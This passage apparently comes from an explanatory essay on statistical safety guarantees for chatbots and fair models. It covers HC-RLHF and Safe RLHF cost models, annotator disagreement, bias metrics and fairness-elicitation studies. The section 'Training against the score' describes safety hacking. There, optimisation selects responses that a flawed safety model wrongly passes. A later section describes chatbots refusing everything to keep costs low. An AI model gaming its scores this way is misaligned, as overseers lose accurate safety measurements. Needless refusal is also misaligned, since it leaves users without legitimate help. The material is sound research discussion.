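| HC-RLHF | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

This was a single trial, which the team acknowledges is too little to estimate either method's failure rate.

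They also had a language model judge the responses. The main text calls the judge GPT-4, but an appendix identifies it as GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. On 100 new prompts, it rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. The result for helpfulness is fairly clear. For harm, a judge with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven about 6 per cent of the time. Neither comparison measures how often the responses were harmful.

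### Where zero lies

A limit on average cost makes sense only if the costs have a meaningful zero, and comparisons alone cannot provide one. Suppose we add the same constant k to every cost, so that C′ = C + k. Then

C′(x, y₁) − C′(x, y₂) = C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂).

The predicted probabilities stay the same, so C′ fits the comparisons exactly as well as C does, but g changes by k. A chatbot with an average cost of 3 fails at τ = 0. With k = −5, its average cost becomes −2 and it passes, although its responses haven't changed.

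*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry scale to a list of harms and sets the average to zero. This is a reasonable convention for ranking harms, but an item at zero is only average for the list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that such scores need separate calibration before anyone uses them to decide what is safe.

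The problem is worse when annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, because we could then add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether a typical answer about medicines is more harmful than a typical answer about burglary, yet g averages over both.

Safe RLHF uses safety labels to set the zero point of its cost scale. Dai and colleagues treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary response whose cost is zero. A response labelled unsafe counts as more harmful than the imaginary one. The model's probability that a response with cost C is labelled unsafe is then σ(C), so a cost of zero means that both labels are equally likely.

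HC-RLHF drops this part of the training, which Chittepu and colleagues describe as artificially inflating the costs of harmful responses and lowering those of harmless ones. They train on comparisons alone. They still treat zero as the line between harmful and harmless, but nothing in their published method ties that line to a human judgement. The 30 clean trials therefore show that the average cost stayed below a particular number, but not how much harm that number represents. The threshold experiment is easier to interpret because both methods used the same cost model, and HC-RLHF reached lower average costs than Safe RLHF.

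A user who has only comparisons could avoid the problem by using the current chatbot as the baseline:

g(θ) = E[C(x, y) | θ] − E[C(x, y) | θ_cur].

If both chatbots answer the same prompts, any constant cancels, even if it differs between prompts. But as in the insulin experiment, a poor baseline sets a low standard.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use comparisons to find out how to improve a model and absolute judgements to find out how close it is to the limit. For an absolute judgement, evaluators see one response and decide whether it is acceptable. If R is its harmlessness score and b the lowest acceptable score, then

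Pr(acceptable) = σ(R − b).

If 60 per cent of evaluators accept a response, its estimated margin is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 above the limit. If half accept it, the margin is zero. As in Safe RLHF, evaluators in effect compare the response with an imaginary one at the limit.

Chen and colleagues use these margins to keep the average within the limit for every version of the model they try during training and for the final one. In three runs with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, no version went over the limit, whereas 43.5 per cent of the versions produced by an existing method did. The existing method reached a higher final helpfulness score, 2.94 against 2.74. The team trained only eight parameters and used no human evaluators, instead simulating 256 for each question with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Real evaluators would be expensive, because in the leading term of the theory, halving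 the permitted shortfall in helpfulness multiplies the number of judgements by 256.

### Do comparisons overwhelm the labels?

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that Safe RLHF's labels do not reliably make zero cost the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Five responses to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels. If all five are safe, the comparisons still push up the cost of the least safe one, and the paper gives an example in which that cost ends up above zero.

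Their count does not match the formula that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both responses' labels with every comparison, so with five responses each label counts four times. If c is the highest cost among the safe responses, each comparison with another safe response pushes c up with a force of at most 1/2, while the accompanying label pushes it down with a force of σ(c), which is more than 1/2 whenever c is above zero. Comparisons with unsafe responses also push c down, provided that annotators never rank a safe response as more harmful than an unsafe one. So if the cost model could fit each response separately, no safe response would end up with a cost above zero.

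Real cost models can't do that because they have to generalise from one text to another, and they can still give safe responses positive costs. Pandit and colleagues train their cost model as a classifier on safe and unsafe labels, without any comparisons of harm. *BSO* (2026) also uses a yes-or-no safety label for each response and uses comparisons only for helpfulness.

### What a tolerance on cost allows

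Even with a fixed zero, a tolerance of −4 is hard to interpret. Costs are in log-odds, which describe how predictably annotators choose one response over another, so a user can't convert an average of −4 into a number of harmful responses. Averaging also lets many mild responses offset a severe one.

When labels have fixed the zero, a user could limit the share of responses with positive costs instead:

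g(θ) = Pr(C(x, y) > 0) − 0.05.

Each response now counts as 0 or 1, so the safety test can use Hoeffding's inequality instead of the t-test. With the 4,000 held-out prompts that HC-RLHF used and δ = 0.1, the margin is only 1.7 percentage points. A chatbot would pass if the cost model flagged no more than 3.3 per cent of its responses.

Later work has mostly continued to constrain the average cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the chatbot's weights unchanged and use the cost model while the chatbot writes. They subtract λ times the cost from the reward, and choose λ on a small set of prompts so that the average cost stays within a budget. They also describe a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which addresses rare severe harm more directly.

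### The error that the guarantee leaves out

Let H be the harm score that careful readers would give a response, on the same scale as C. Then

E[H] − τ = (E[C] − τ) + E[H − C].

The safety test puts an upper bound on E[C] − τ that accounts for sampling error, the chance that the held-out prompts make the chatbot look safer than it is. The test does not bound E[H − C], the average amount by which the cost model underestimates harm. More held-out prompts would give a more precise estimate of the average cost, but they would not make the cost model more accurate.

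This error can be large. On Dai and colleagues' own test data, the unified cost model matched the annotators' safety labels 86 per cent of the time and their harm comparisons 70 per cent. Pandit and colleagues asked experts to check responses that cost models had classified as safe. The experts judged unsafe 8 of the 94 responses that Safe RLHF's cost model had passed and 72 of the 786 that the team's own model had passed, about 9 per cent in each case.

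A user can bring this error under the guarantee by having people label the held-out responses. The guarantee would then cover harm as those people judge it. The cost model would still guide training, but the user would test the candidate with the human labels. Mistakes by the cost model could then cause NSF but could not weaken the guarantee. In the earlier worked example, 1,000 cases were enough to confirm a limit of 10 per cent when 6 per cent of the outcomes were bad, and people can read that many responses.

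### Alarming words and refusals

Cost models can also score harmless text as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to words such as "dangerous" even in harmless text. In one example, a user asks how a character in a novel could pick a lock. The response says this is impossible without a lockpick and recommends a locksmith, and the cost model scores it as unsafe. The model also scores a refusal to help someone steal government data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal calls the method dangerous and unethical.

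Pandit and colleagues collected the Safe RLHF chatbot's responses to 1,000 prompts. Experts confirmed at least 714 of them as safe, but the Safe RLHF cost model accepted only 86 of those. On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words, the cost model scored 0.07, while human judges scored 0.89. It seems to have treated nearly everything as harmful, including correct refusals. This is much worse than the 86 per cent that Dai and colleagues reported, so the cost model may work well only on text like its training data. Pandit and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method.

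A cost model with these faults could make a chatbot avoid useful warnings because of the words in them. With a better cost model, refusing everything would be an easy way to keep costs low, much as idle robots avoid breaking safety rules. HC-RLHF's objective rewards helpfulness, which discourages this, but its guarantee covers only the cost. A user who also wants a guarantee against needless refusals needs another constraint, such as

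g₂(θ) = Pr(refusal | harmless request) − 0.05.

Someone then has to decide which requests are harmless, and the held-out data must include enough harmless requests that sound dangerous. Otherwise, a chatbot that answers ordinary questions about cooking but refuses every question about medicines could pass.

### Training against the score

A cost model may be accurate on ordinary responses but much less accurate on those that training selects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a learned score can fit the recorded preferences well and still mislead once a system optimises against it. Training favours responses with good scores, and some of those scores are good only because the scoring model is wrong.

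Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a simple version of this problem, in which a system generates N responses to a prompt, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest reward. Suppose 1 per cent of all responses are unsafe but pass the safety model, and the reward model scores each of these above every safe response. Although the safety model's average error is small, the system then returns an unsafe response with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63 per cent for N = 100 and over 99 per cent for N = 500.

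Real reward models are less perverse. The team generated 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harm. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and ranked those that passed with Safe RLHF's reward model. Another classifier judged the selected responses. As the number of candidates per prompt, N, rose from 1 to 256, the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1 to 13.4 per cent. With a different reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8 per cent. Whether more searching makes the result less safe therefore depends on which of the accepted responses the reward model ranks highest.

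HC-RLHF uses the same cost model to score responses during training and in the safety test, so testing on held-out prompts would not reveal that model's errors. If the model underestimates the harm in a certain style of writing, training can move the chatbot towards that style, and its responses to the held-out prompts will also get scores that are too low. A second cost model, trained on other people's judgements, would catch some of these errors but would probably share others, so human labels on the final responses are a better check.

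### When annotators disagree

Harm scores also depend on who labels the data. In Safe RLHF, annotators agreed with one another about safety 66.5 per cent of the time. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) had several language models label BeaverTails, the source of HC-RLHF's preference data. Each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of the samples. Since people usually disagree more than language models do, the paper estimates that having different people relabel the data could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels.

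*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns in such disagreement by asking 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Many of the prompts were deliberately borderline. People disagreed most about prompts of medium to high harm, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. A threshold for unacceptable harm is likely to fall in this range. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and men and more educated people lower ones. These traits explained about 2 per cent of the overall variation on their own and 7 per cent with combinations of them included, while features of the prompts explained 27 per cent.

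Scores fitted with the Bradley–Terry model don't show whether people disagree or are merely indifferent. Suppose 60 per cent of people are certain that response A is much more harmful than response B, and the other 40 per cent are certain of the opposite. The model gives A a harm score about 0.4 higher than B's. The gap would be the same if everyone thought the two were almost equally harmful and chose nearly at random. In the first case, whichever response the chatbot gives, at least 40 per cent of people will think it has done something seriously wrong.

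A user could train a separate cost model for each group of annotators and set g to the highest of the groups' average costs minus τ, so that a chatbot passes only if it is acceptable to every group. Each model would need safety labels to set its own zero point, and the developers would have to collect enough judgements from each group. Li and colleagues found that fitting safety models to individual people's judgements significantly improved predictions, although they still had much room for improvement.

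Language models also disagree when they replace people as judges of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models gave fairly similar verdicts about violence but differed about advice in regulated fields. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, rated most responses containing such advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it at all. Choosing Haiku as the judge therefore means adopting this view of what chatbots are for.

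The annotators' gender can also affect harm scores. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, women gave higher average harm scores than men, both for harm to themselves and for harm to others. A cost model trained mostly on men's scores may underestimate harm as women see it, even if it predicts its annotators' scores perfectly.

### Measuring gender bias in text

A cost model scores one response at a time, but gender bias often appears only when we compare many. If a chatbot writes reference letters that praise men for brilliance and women for kindness, each letter may be harmless on its own. The user needs a measure of the difference, such as

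g(θ) = |E[S | letter about a man] − E[S | letter about a woman]| − ε,

where S is a classifier's score for how strongly a letter praises ability. The two sets of requests should describe equally qualified people. The classifier may be biased as well, and give the same praise a lower score when it appears beside a woman's name. Swapping the names in finished letters and scoring them again would reveal this.

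Many benchmarks avoid open-ended text and use multiple-choice questions. A widely used one is *BBQ* by Parrish and colleagues (2022). Some of its questions give too little information to answer. For example, a question of this type might mention a man and a woman leaving a maths class and ask which of them is bad at maths. The correct answer is that we can't tell. For these questions, the bias score is

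(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / all answers that pick a person − 1).

Suppose a model answers 100 such questions. It answers 90 of them by saying it can't tell, picks the stereotyped person 8 times and picks the other person twice. Its score is 0.1 × (1.6 − 1) = 0.06. A model that never picks anyone scores zero, and so does one that always picks someone but picks the stereotyped person exactly half the time. A constraint on this score alone would accept both models, so it should be paired with a minimum accuracy.

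A low score on such questions is weak evidence of how a model writes stories or judges job applicants. The direction of the bias also matters, because a g that counts only bias against women would accept any amount of bias against men, and the hiring audit described earlier found bias against men in some newer models.

*StereoTales* (2026) examines stereotypes in open-ended text in several languages. People and 23 language models rated how harmful 1,580 associations were. The language models usually agreed with one another more than the people did, but some were consistently more lenient. Google's Gemini and Gemma models rated almost every kind of association as less harmful than people did, by up to about one point, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 nano were close to the human ratings or slightly above them. The model families differed mainly in overall severity, so changing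 the model used as a judge has much the same effect as adding a constant to every harm score, and the same tolerance may be strict with one judge but lenient with another. Averaging the judges' ratings matched human opinion better than any single judge did.

A model's agreement with people also varies by topic. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which tests safety in South Asian languages, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators less on gender and caste discrimination (Cohen's kappa of 0.61) than on harmful instructions (0.71). Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

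### Defining the bias before scoring it

Wallach and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) that evaluations of generative AI often go straight from a broad concept, such as stereotyping, to a benchmark. They recommend working through four levels: the broad concept with all its competing meanings, an explicit definition, an instrument to measure what has been defined, and the scores the instrument produces.

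For gender stereotyping, the definition might be "text that presents a job or trait as typical of one gender". The instrument for identifying responses that contain such text could be a set of instructions for annotators or a trained classifier. People can object to a written definition without understanding the classifier. Someone might point out that this one covers a true sentence reporting that most nurses are women, and ask whether that should count. If the team had gone straight from the word "stereotyping" to a classifier, the answer would depend on whatever its annotators decided. The written definition doesn't settle the disagreement, but it separates disputes about what stereotyping means from disputes about whether the classifier detects it. Safe RLHF's 14 categories give annotators some guidance of this kind, but its cost model combines their judgements into one number, so a user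 who sees a high cost can't tell which kind of harm it reflects.

### When different treatment is correct

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang and colleagues challenge the assumption behind many bias measures that a model should treat all groups alike. US law makes men but not women liable for the military draft, so a chatbot that gives men and women the same answer about it is wrong. The same word can also harm one group more than another. For example, calling Muslims terrorists may be more harmful than calling girls terrorists, because it repeats a common prejudice.

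Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions covering eight situations, some about facts and others about values. They measure how often a model distinguishes between groups when it should, and how often the distinctions it makes are justified. They tested ten models and found that the ability to make these distinctions well is separate from what existing fairness benchmarks measure, and that common methods for reducing bias can make models worse at it. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

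Suppose a test has 100 questions for which men and women should get the same answer and 100 for which they should get different answers. A chatbot that ignores gender has no gap between its answers for men and women, so it satisfies any g that limits the gap, but it gets half the questions wrong. To catch this, the user could set one constraint on unjustified differences and another on missed ones. Somebody must first sort the questions into the two kinds. For questions about the military draft, they can look up the law, but annotators may disagree about whether an insult does more harm to one group than another.

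## Whether a formal measure matches what people intend

Someone has to turn judgements about harm and fairness into a formula, a set of labels or a written rule, and a guarantee about g doesn't help with the problems that can arise in doing so. That person may be unable to express what they mean in the terms available, the people involved may mean different things, or nobody may have thought of the behaviour that later causes trouble.

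### Putting an intention into the available terms

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched eleven practitioners use fairness software for the first time. All had come across fairness problems at work. Before the interview, each built a model from about 650 Portuguese school records to help decide which students should get extra tutoring. Each then spent an hour with the researchers, exploring Fairlearn and a similar IBM toolkit, AIF360, before choosing one and trying to apply it to their own model while thinking aloud.

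Seven of them had set out to predict a number, but five switched to yes-or-no predictions when they saw that the toolkits supported these better. The switch affects which errors a fairness measure can detect. Suppose marks run from 0 to 20 and students below 10 get tutoring. A model that predicts 9 for a girl who will get 3 is badly wrong about her mark but puts her in the right category. If it did this to many girls and no boys, a limit on the gap in mean errors between the two groups would detect the problem, but a limit on the gap in false negative rates would not.

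Nine of the eleven participants assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive attributes, and none of the seven considered whether other information might act as a proxy for those attributes. Deleting the column for a sensitive attribute also makes most group measures impossible to compute. Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason about what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute would imply.

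The short session may have encouraged copying, but participants said they face similar time pressure at work. Deng and colleagues also ran a survey, in which 14 of the 24 people who answered the relevant question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. The study shows what can go wrong, but it had too few participants to estimate how often this happens.

Three years later, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025). The recruitment messages did not mention fairness, to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about it. When asked what fairness meant, twelve participants talked about balanced, accurate or unbiased data, ten about how a model behaves towards people with different sensitive attributes,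 and four about ethical responsibility. Some gave more than one answer.

The most common answer, balanced training data, is hard to turn into a constraint because the measure g is a function of the solution, not of the data. Asking for balanced data does not specify how the model should behave, and in the hiring simulation a model trained on evenly balanced groups still favoured one of them. One participant who saw fairness as an ethical matter said, "I don't have a quantification for it". Another thought that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80 per cent, which is a requirement on the objective f and does not involve groups. A few already had something close to a measure. One sent a chatbot the same query in test cases for Christians and Muslims, and considered the chatbot fair if the results were equal.

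The interviewers explained fairness to participants who did not know the term, and the answers then improved. A short explanation may help, but answers given after it don't show what people would have done unaided. The last fourteen participants all said they had no formal technique for promoting fairness.

Written requirements can be just as unclear. Boufaied and colleagues give the example of a rule that a loan system must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". Read literally, the rule could stop a lender from considering income. Whoever wrote it probably meant something narrower, but the developer has to guess what.

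People without technical training can say more about what they consider fair when someone helps them. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 people with no AI expertise worked through a credit-rating example. They chose which features mattered for fairness, which metric suited each feature and how much unfairness was acceptable. Features that are not legally protected were important to them, and so were metrics they made up themselves. Offering them only standard measures for race and sex would have missed part of what they wanted. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), Cheng, Bullock and colleagues combined an interface for examining a model's predictions with an interview, and report that this let people convey their views fully. An interview takes more effort than offering a list of measures, but it can reveal that none of the listed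 measures matches what people want.

### People who mean different things

Even people who can express themselves clearly may disagree. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that many people who can't define fairness can still recognise unfair treatment. For example, after an umpire penalised Serena Williams for what she said to him at the 2018 US Open, another player, James Blake, wrote that he had said worse without being penalised. Blake could compare the two cases without a general theory of fairness.

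Their method turns such comparisons into constraints. If someone marks two people, A and B, as deserving equal treatment, the model's probabilities of a positive prediction for them may differ by at most γ. Written as a measure of undesirable behaviour, this is

g(θ) = max |p_θ(A) − p_θ(B)| − γ,

where p_θ is the probability under the model θ and the maximum runs over all the pairs that the person marked. The general method also accepts one-sided judgements, such as "B should do at least as well as A".

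In the experiment, 43 undergraduates each saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS records. They saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history and current charge, but not whether the person reoffended. They marked the pairs they thought the model should treat equally. For each student, the researchers trained the most accurate model they could find under that student's constraints, using a range of values for γ.

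Without constraints, the best model was wrong about 32 per cent of the time, and the most demanding sets of constraints raised the error rate to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. For some students, the algorithm could remove much of the unequal treatment with a slight loss of accuracy, but for others it could do no better than mix the best model's predictions with random ones. Students who marked more pairs tended to get less accurate models (the correlation was 0.69 with γ at 0.3), but the number of pairs was only part of the explanation, because error rates still varied by nearly eight percentage points among students who imposed about 16 constraints.

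Jung and colleagues also pooled all 1,432 constraints. The most accurate model broke the average constraint by only about 25 per cent, so roughly a quarter of the constraints accounted for all the conflict with accuracy. But much of the apparent agreement between the students and the model would occur by chance, because if a model labels a share s of defendants high risk, two random defendants get the same label with probability s² + (1 − s)², which is never below one half.

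The students' judgements also matched standard measures only loosely. As the researchers tightened γ, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants tended to shrink, but the relationship was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups. Part of this shrinkage would happen whatever the students' judgements were, because tight constraints push everyone's predictions closer together, which reduces most gaps between groups.

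None of the students was subject to COMPAS, and the paper warns against using the results to change policy. The marks also don't show why a student marked a pair. One student might mark a Black and a white defendant with different records because she thinks a few extra arrests don't matter. Another might mark the same pair because he thinks police arrest Black people too readily. The two students would disagree about a pair of white defendants with the same difference in arrests.

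Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked which existing definition of fairness best fits people's judgements. They recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. In each test, a participant saw the race, gender and true outcome of ten imaginary people, along with the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. The participant chose the more discriminatory algorithm and explained why. After each answer, a program picked the next test from 9,262 possibilities to separate the candidate definitions quickly. Twenty tests were enough, whereas in simulations random tests took at least 600.

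| Definition that best fitted a participant's choices | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false discovery rates | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| None with high confidence | 14% | 24% |

The false discovery rate is the share of positive predictions that are wrong. The researchers had preregistered their predictions that equal error rates would be the best match for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

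Demographic parity may have fitted the most participants because it is the easiest definition to see. Participants can count the positive predictions in each group, while the other definitions require comparing every prediction with the truth. To check this, Srivastava and colleagues tried a second interface that displayed the gap under each definition. With it, demographic parity fitted 17 of 20 participants for crime and 9 of 20 for cancer. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as majority support, but 9 of 20 is slightly less than half, and twenty people are too few to settle the question.

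Judging which of two algorithms looks more discriminatory is also different from deciding what a hospital should enforce. In a separate survey, participants chose among three algorithms for medical screening. The first was right for 89 per cent of women and 99 per cent of men, the second for 90 and 92 per cent, and the third for 86 per cent of both, making it equal but less accurate for everyone than the other two. Participants gave more weight to accuracy, and less to equality, when the illness was skin cancer than when it was flu.

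Other studies found different preferences when they asked about different decisions. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018), people rated dividing $50,000 between two loan applicants in proportion to their repayment rates as fairer than dividing it equally. With repayment rates of 80 and 20 per cent, the proportional split would be $40,000 and $10,000. In *Statistical Equity* (2020), online workers strongly preferred a notion of equity related to affirmative action in only two of four scenarios.

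Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested whether people's judgements of fairness depend on why groups differ. Their 85 participants, mostly young and with some technical background, considered a system for detecting cancer in two racial groups. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88 per cent accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78 per cent accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three combined systems, with accuracies of 88 per cent for both groups, 83 per cent for both, or 88 per cent for Race A and 78 per cent for Race B.

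Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. This is surprising, because the system with 88 per cent accuracy for both groups would help Race B without harming Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the separate models as a reference point. Participants may also have concluded that cancer was harder to detect in one group. Their preference for keeping the gap was clearest when the group with lower accuracy had more training data, so a shortage of data could not explain the gap. When that group had less data, the ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly.

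The study shows that a preference for equality can disappear once people learn something about its cause, and g normally contains no information about causes. It does not overturn the earlier result, because it did not offer demographic parity as an option. Its significance levels are also approximate, because it used tests meant for separate groups of people although the same people rated every system.

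Researchers also disagree about whether judgements of fairness vary between groups of people. Srivastava and colleagues found no significant variation by gender, race, age, education or politics. In their crime scenario, demographic parity matched the judgements of 82 per cent of white participants and 72 per cent of the others, but a sample of 100 people is too small to show whether that gap is real. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites research in which age, gender, cultural background and experience with AI all affected judgements. A user who wants to know what people consider fair in a particular decision will probably have to ask the people it concerns.

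### Risks that nobody considered

Asking people helps only with behaviour that somebody has thought of. The Seldonian Toolkit developers describe their algorithms as more obedient, but acknowledge that obedience does not solve other safety problems. If a user overlooks a risk and sets no constraint for it, the algorithm will not discover the risk or warn the user. It can return a model that has a valid guarantee for every listed behaviour but does something worse that is unlisted.

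A formal measure may leave out some of the people a system affects. According to *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023), most formal definitions of fairness represent only the people about whom a system makes decisions, and omit others, such as the dependents of someone eligible for parole. If g averages over prisoners, it won't measure what happens to their children, however much data about prisoners is collected.

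It may also concern which actions are possible. Nashed and colleagues imagine a power company whose software can set only a high or a low price. When a normal price would be best, the software may choose the high one, and customers pay more than they need to. Similarly, if the software treats several neighbourhoods as one, it may cut off all of them when cutting off one would do. Comparing the available policies would not reveal either problem, because every policy in Θ has the same limitation. Someone has to notice that an option is missing and build a more detailed model, which takes more resources.

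A very general rule, such as "never harm anyone", would in principle cover unforeseen cases, but someone would still have to define harm. Nashed and colleagues note that it is extremely difficult to write rules that are both general and effective.

### Trials, incidents and revised measures

A trial deployment can expose some of these risks before they affect many people. The Seldonian Toolkit developers compare the evidence for a new model with the evidence for a new drug. Clinical trials in the United States start with roughly 20 to 80 people and build up to as many as 3,000. If a model causes an unforeseen injury to one person in a thousand, a trial with 80 people has a 92 per cent chance of including no injury. With 3,000 people, that chance falls to 5 per cent. Someone must still recognise that the model caused the injury, and a trial that ends after three months will miss harms that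 take two years to appear.

Reviewing incidents after deployment covers more people and more time, but somebody has to be harmed first. It works best for events that are easy to see, such as the chess robot breaking a boy's finger. Unfairness often produces no such event. If a lender's model wrongly refuses an extra 3 per cent of the women who would repay, each of them sees only her own refusal, which doesn't look like an incident. To find the pattern, the lender would have to compare groups routinely, including groups and outcomes that are not in g.

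When people discover a problem, they can add it to g, but the existing guarantee does not cover the new measure. The user has to run the algorithm again, and every run brings another chance of failure. One simple solution is to allow the first version of g a failure probability of δ/2, the second δ/4, the third δ/8 and so on. These add up to no more than δ, however many revisions follow, provided that each version gets fresh held-out data. The amount of data each version needs grows slowly. With δ = 0.05, the fifth version is allowed a failure probability of about 0.16 per cent, and in the earlier worked example it would need about 2,000 held-out cases instead of 940.

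A revision to g can also rule out the safe fallback. If NSF means keeping the current model, and that model caused the incident, it may fail the revised g. The user then needs another fallback, such as an older system or a human decision-maker, and should arrange it before deployment.

### Who should choose the measure

The Seldonian framework lets the user choose g. According to the Seldonian Toolkit developers, the user is typically a data scientist, and the algorithm's designer cannot know which definition of undesirable behaviour will suit problems they have never seen. The user also knows the data and can act quickly. For a child's robot or a shop's sales forecast, there may be no reason to involve anyone else.

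Leaving the choice of measure to the user is harder to defend when the model judges other people. The practitioners in the think-aloud study knew how to build models, but few of them thought about what a fairness measure meant. Users may also benefit from a particular result. The classifier described earlier, which assessed 1,000 people in each of two groups, passed two fairness measures and failed four. A company that wanted to keep it could choose one of the measures it passed and truthfully report that the model had passed a fairness test at 95 per cent confidence.

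The Seldonian Toolkit developers also want a wider group than data scientists to decide such cases. For loan approvals, they name social scientists, lending experts, representatives of the communities concerned and perhaps lawmakers, with fairness researchers to explain which combinations are possible. The framework allows this, because an algorithm that accepts any g can accept one that a committee wrote. Practitioners seem to want the help. When Deng and colleagues asked in a survey whom they would consult on a fairness issue, 21 of the 27 who answered named legal and regulatory experts.

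Jung and colleagues give two reasons to consult the people a decision affects. They cite philosophers who hold that these people, and experts who know the decision's context, are the best judges of whether it is fair. They also cite work on the imbalance of power that arises when only researchers and designers are consulted. *EARN Fairness* (2024) showed that such consultation is possible on a small scale by trying out a process for explaining and negotiating fairness metrics with 18 people who had no background in AI.

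But a group has to settle its disagreements. When Jung and colleagues enforced all 43 students' constraints together, the algorithm could again do no better than mix accurate predictions with random ones. Their method can relax the constraints by weighting each one by the share of people who support it and limiting the average violation. Breaking a constraint that 5 per cent of people support counts only a twentieth as much as breaking a unanimous one. If that 5 per cent are the only members of a minority on the panel, the others can outvote them on how they are treated. Consultation also takes effort, and Jung and colleagues used students because people directly affected by COMPAS, such as prison inmates, were hard to reach.

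A regulator could instead leave the choice to the institution but require written reasons for it. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose that institutions prepare a "Validity Case" for any claim about people that has serious consequences. The case would set out the claim, the evidence and assumptions behind it, and the uses the evidence supports. Independent reviewers would examine the case, and the institution would monitor the system afterwards. If the justification failed, the institution might have to narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions.

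The main example is a model that accurately predicts how long employees will stay in a job. An employer takes a low prediction as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence, and rejects her. The model's accuracy justifies neither the inference nor the rejection, because people also leave jobs over bad working conditions or better offers. The Validity Case would require a user to defend the idea that the model measures diligence, which a fairness constraint alone would not.

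It would also make hidden assumptions explicit. The same records can fit a range of explanations, as in the drug trial that could not show how many deaths the drug had caused. Mukundan and colleagues would require the institution to justify the assumption it relies on, or to ask whether its decision is still justified under all of those explanations.

Mukundan and colleagues cite Article 10(2)(d) of the EU's AI Act, which concerns assumptions about what data measure in high-risk systems, and voluntary guidance on construct validity from NIST, the US standards agency. They go further in their own proposal, asking for a justification of each specific claim.

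The main practical objection is that a written case takes time and expertise to prepare and review. Institutions under pressure might copy standard text, as the practitioners copied standard code. A large company could also afford a more persuasive document than a small charity, even if its measure were no better. The authors apply the same standard to interviews and work samples, so an employer could not avoid it by abandoning the model.

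A Validity Case also cannot settle a disagreement about values. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica and Northpointe could each have written a sound one, because ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's predictive values both measured what they were supposed to measure. Mukundan and colleagues accept that statistical fit cannot settle questions of definition. Somebody would still have to choose between the two measures, but with a Validity Case, a defendant labelled high risk could find out who had chosen and why, and would have something specific to challenge.
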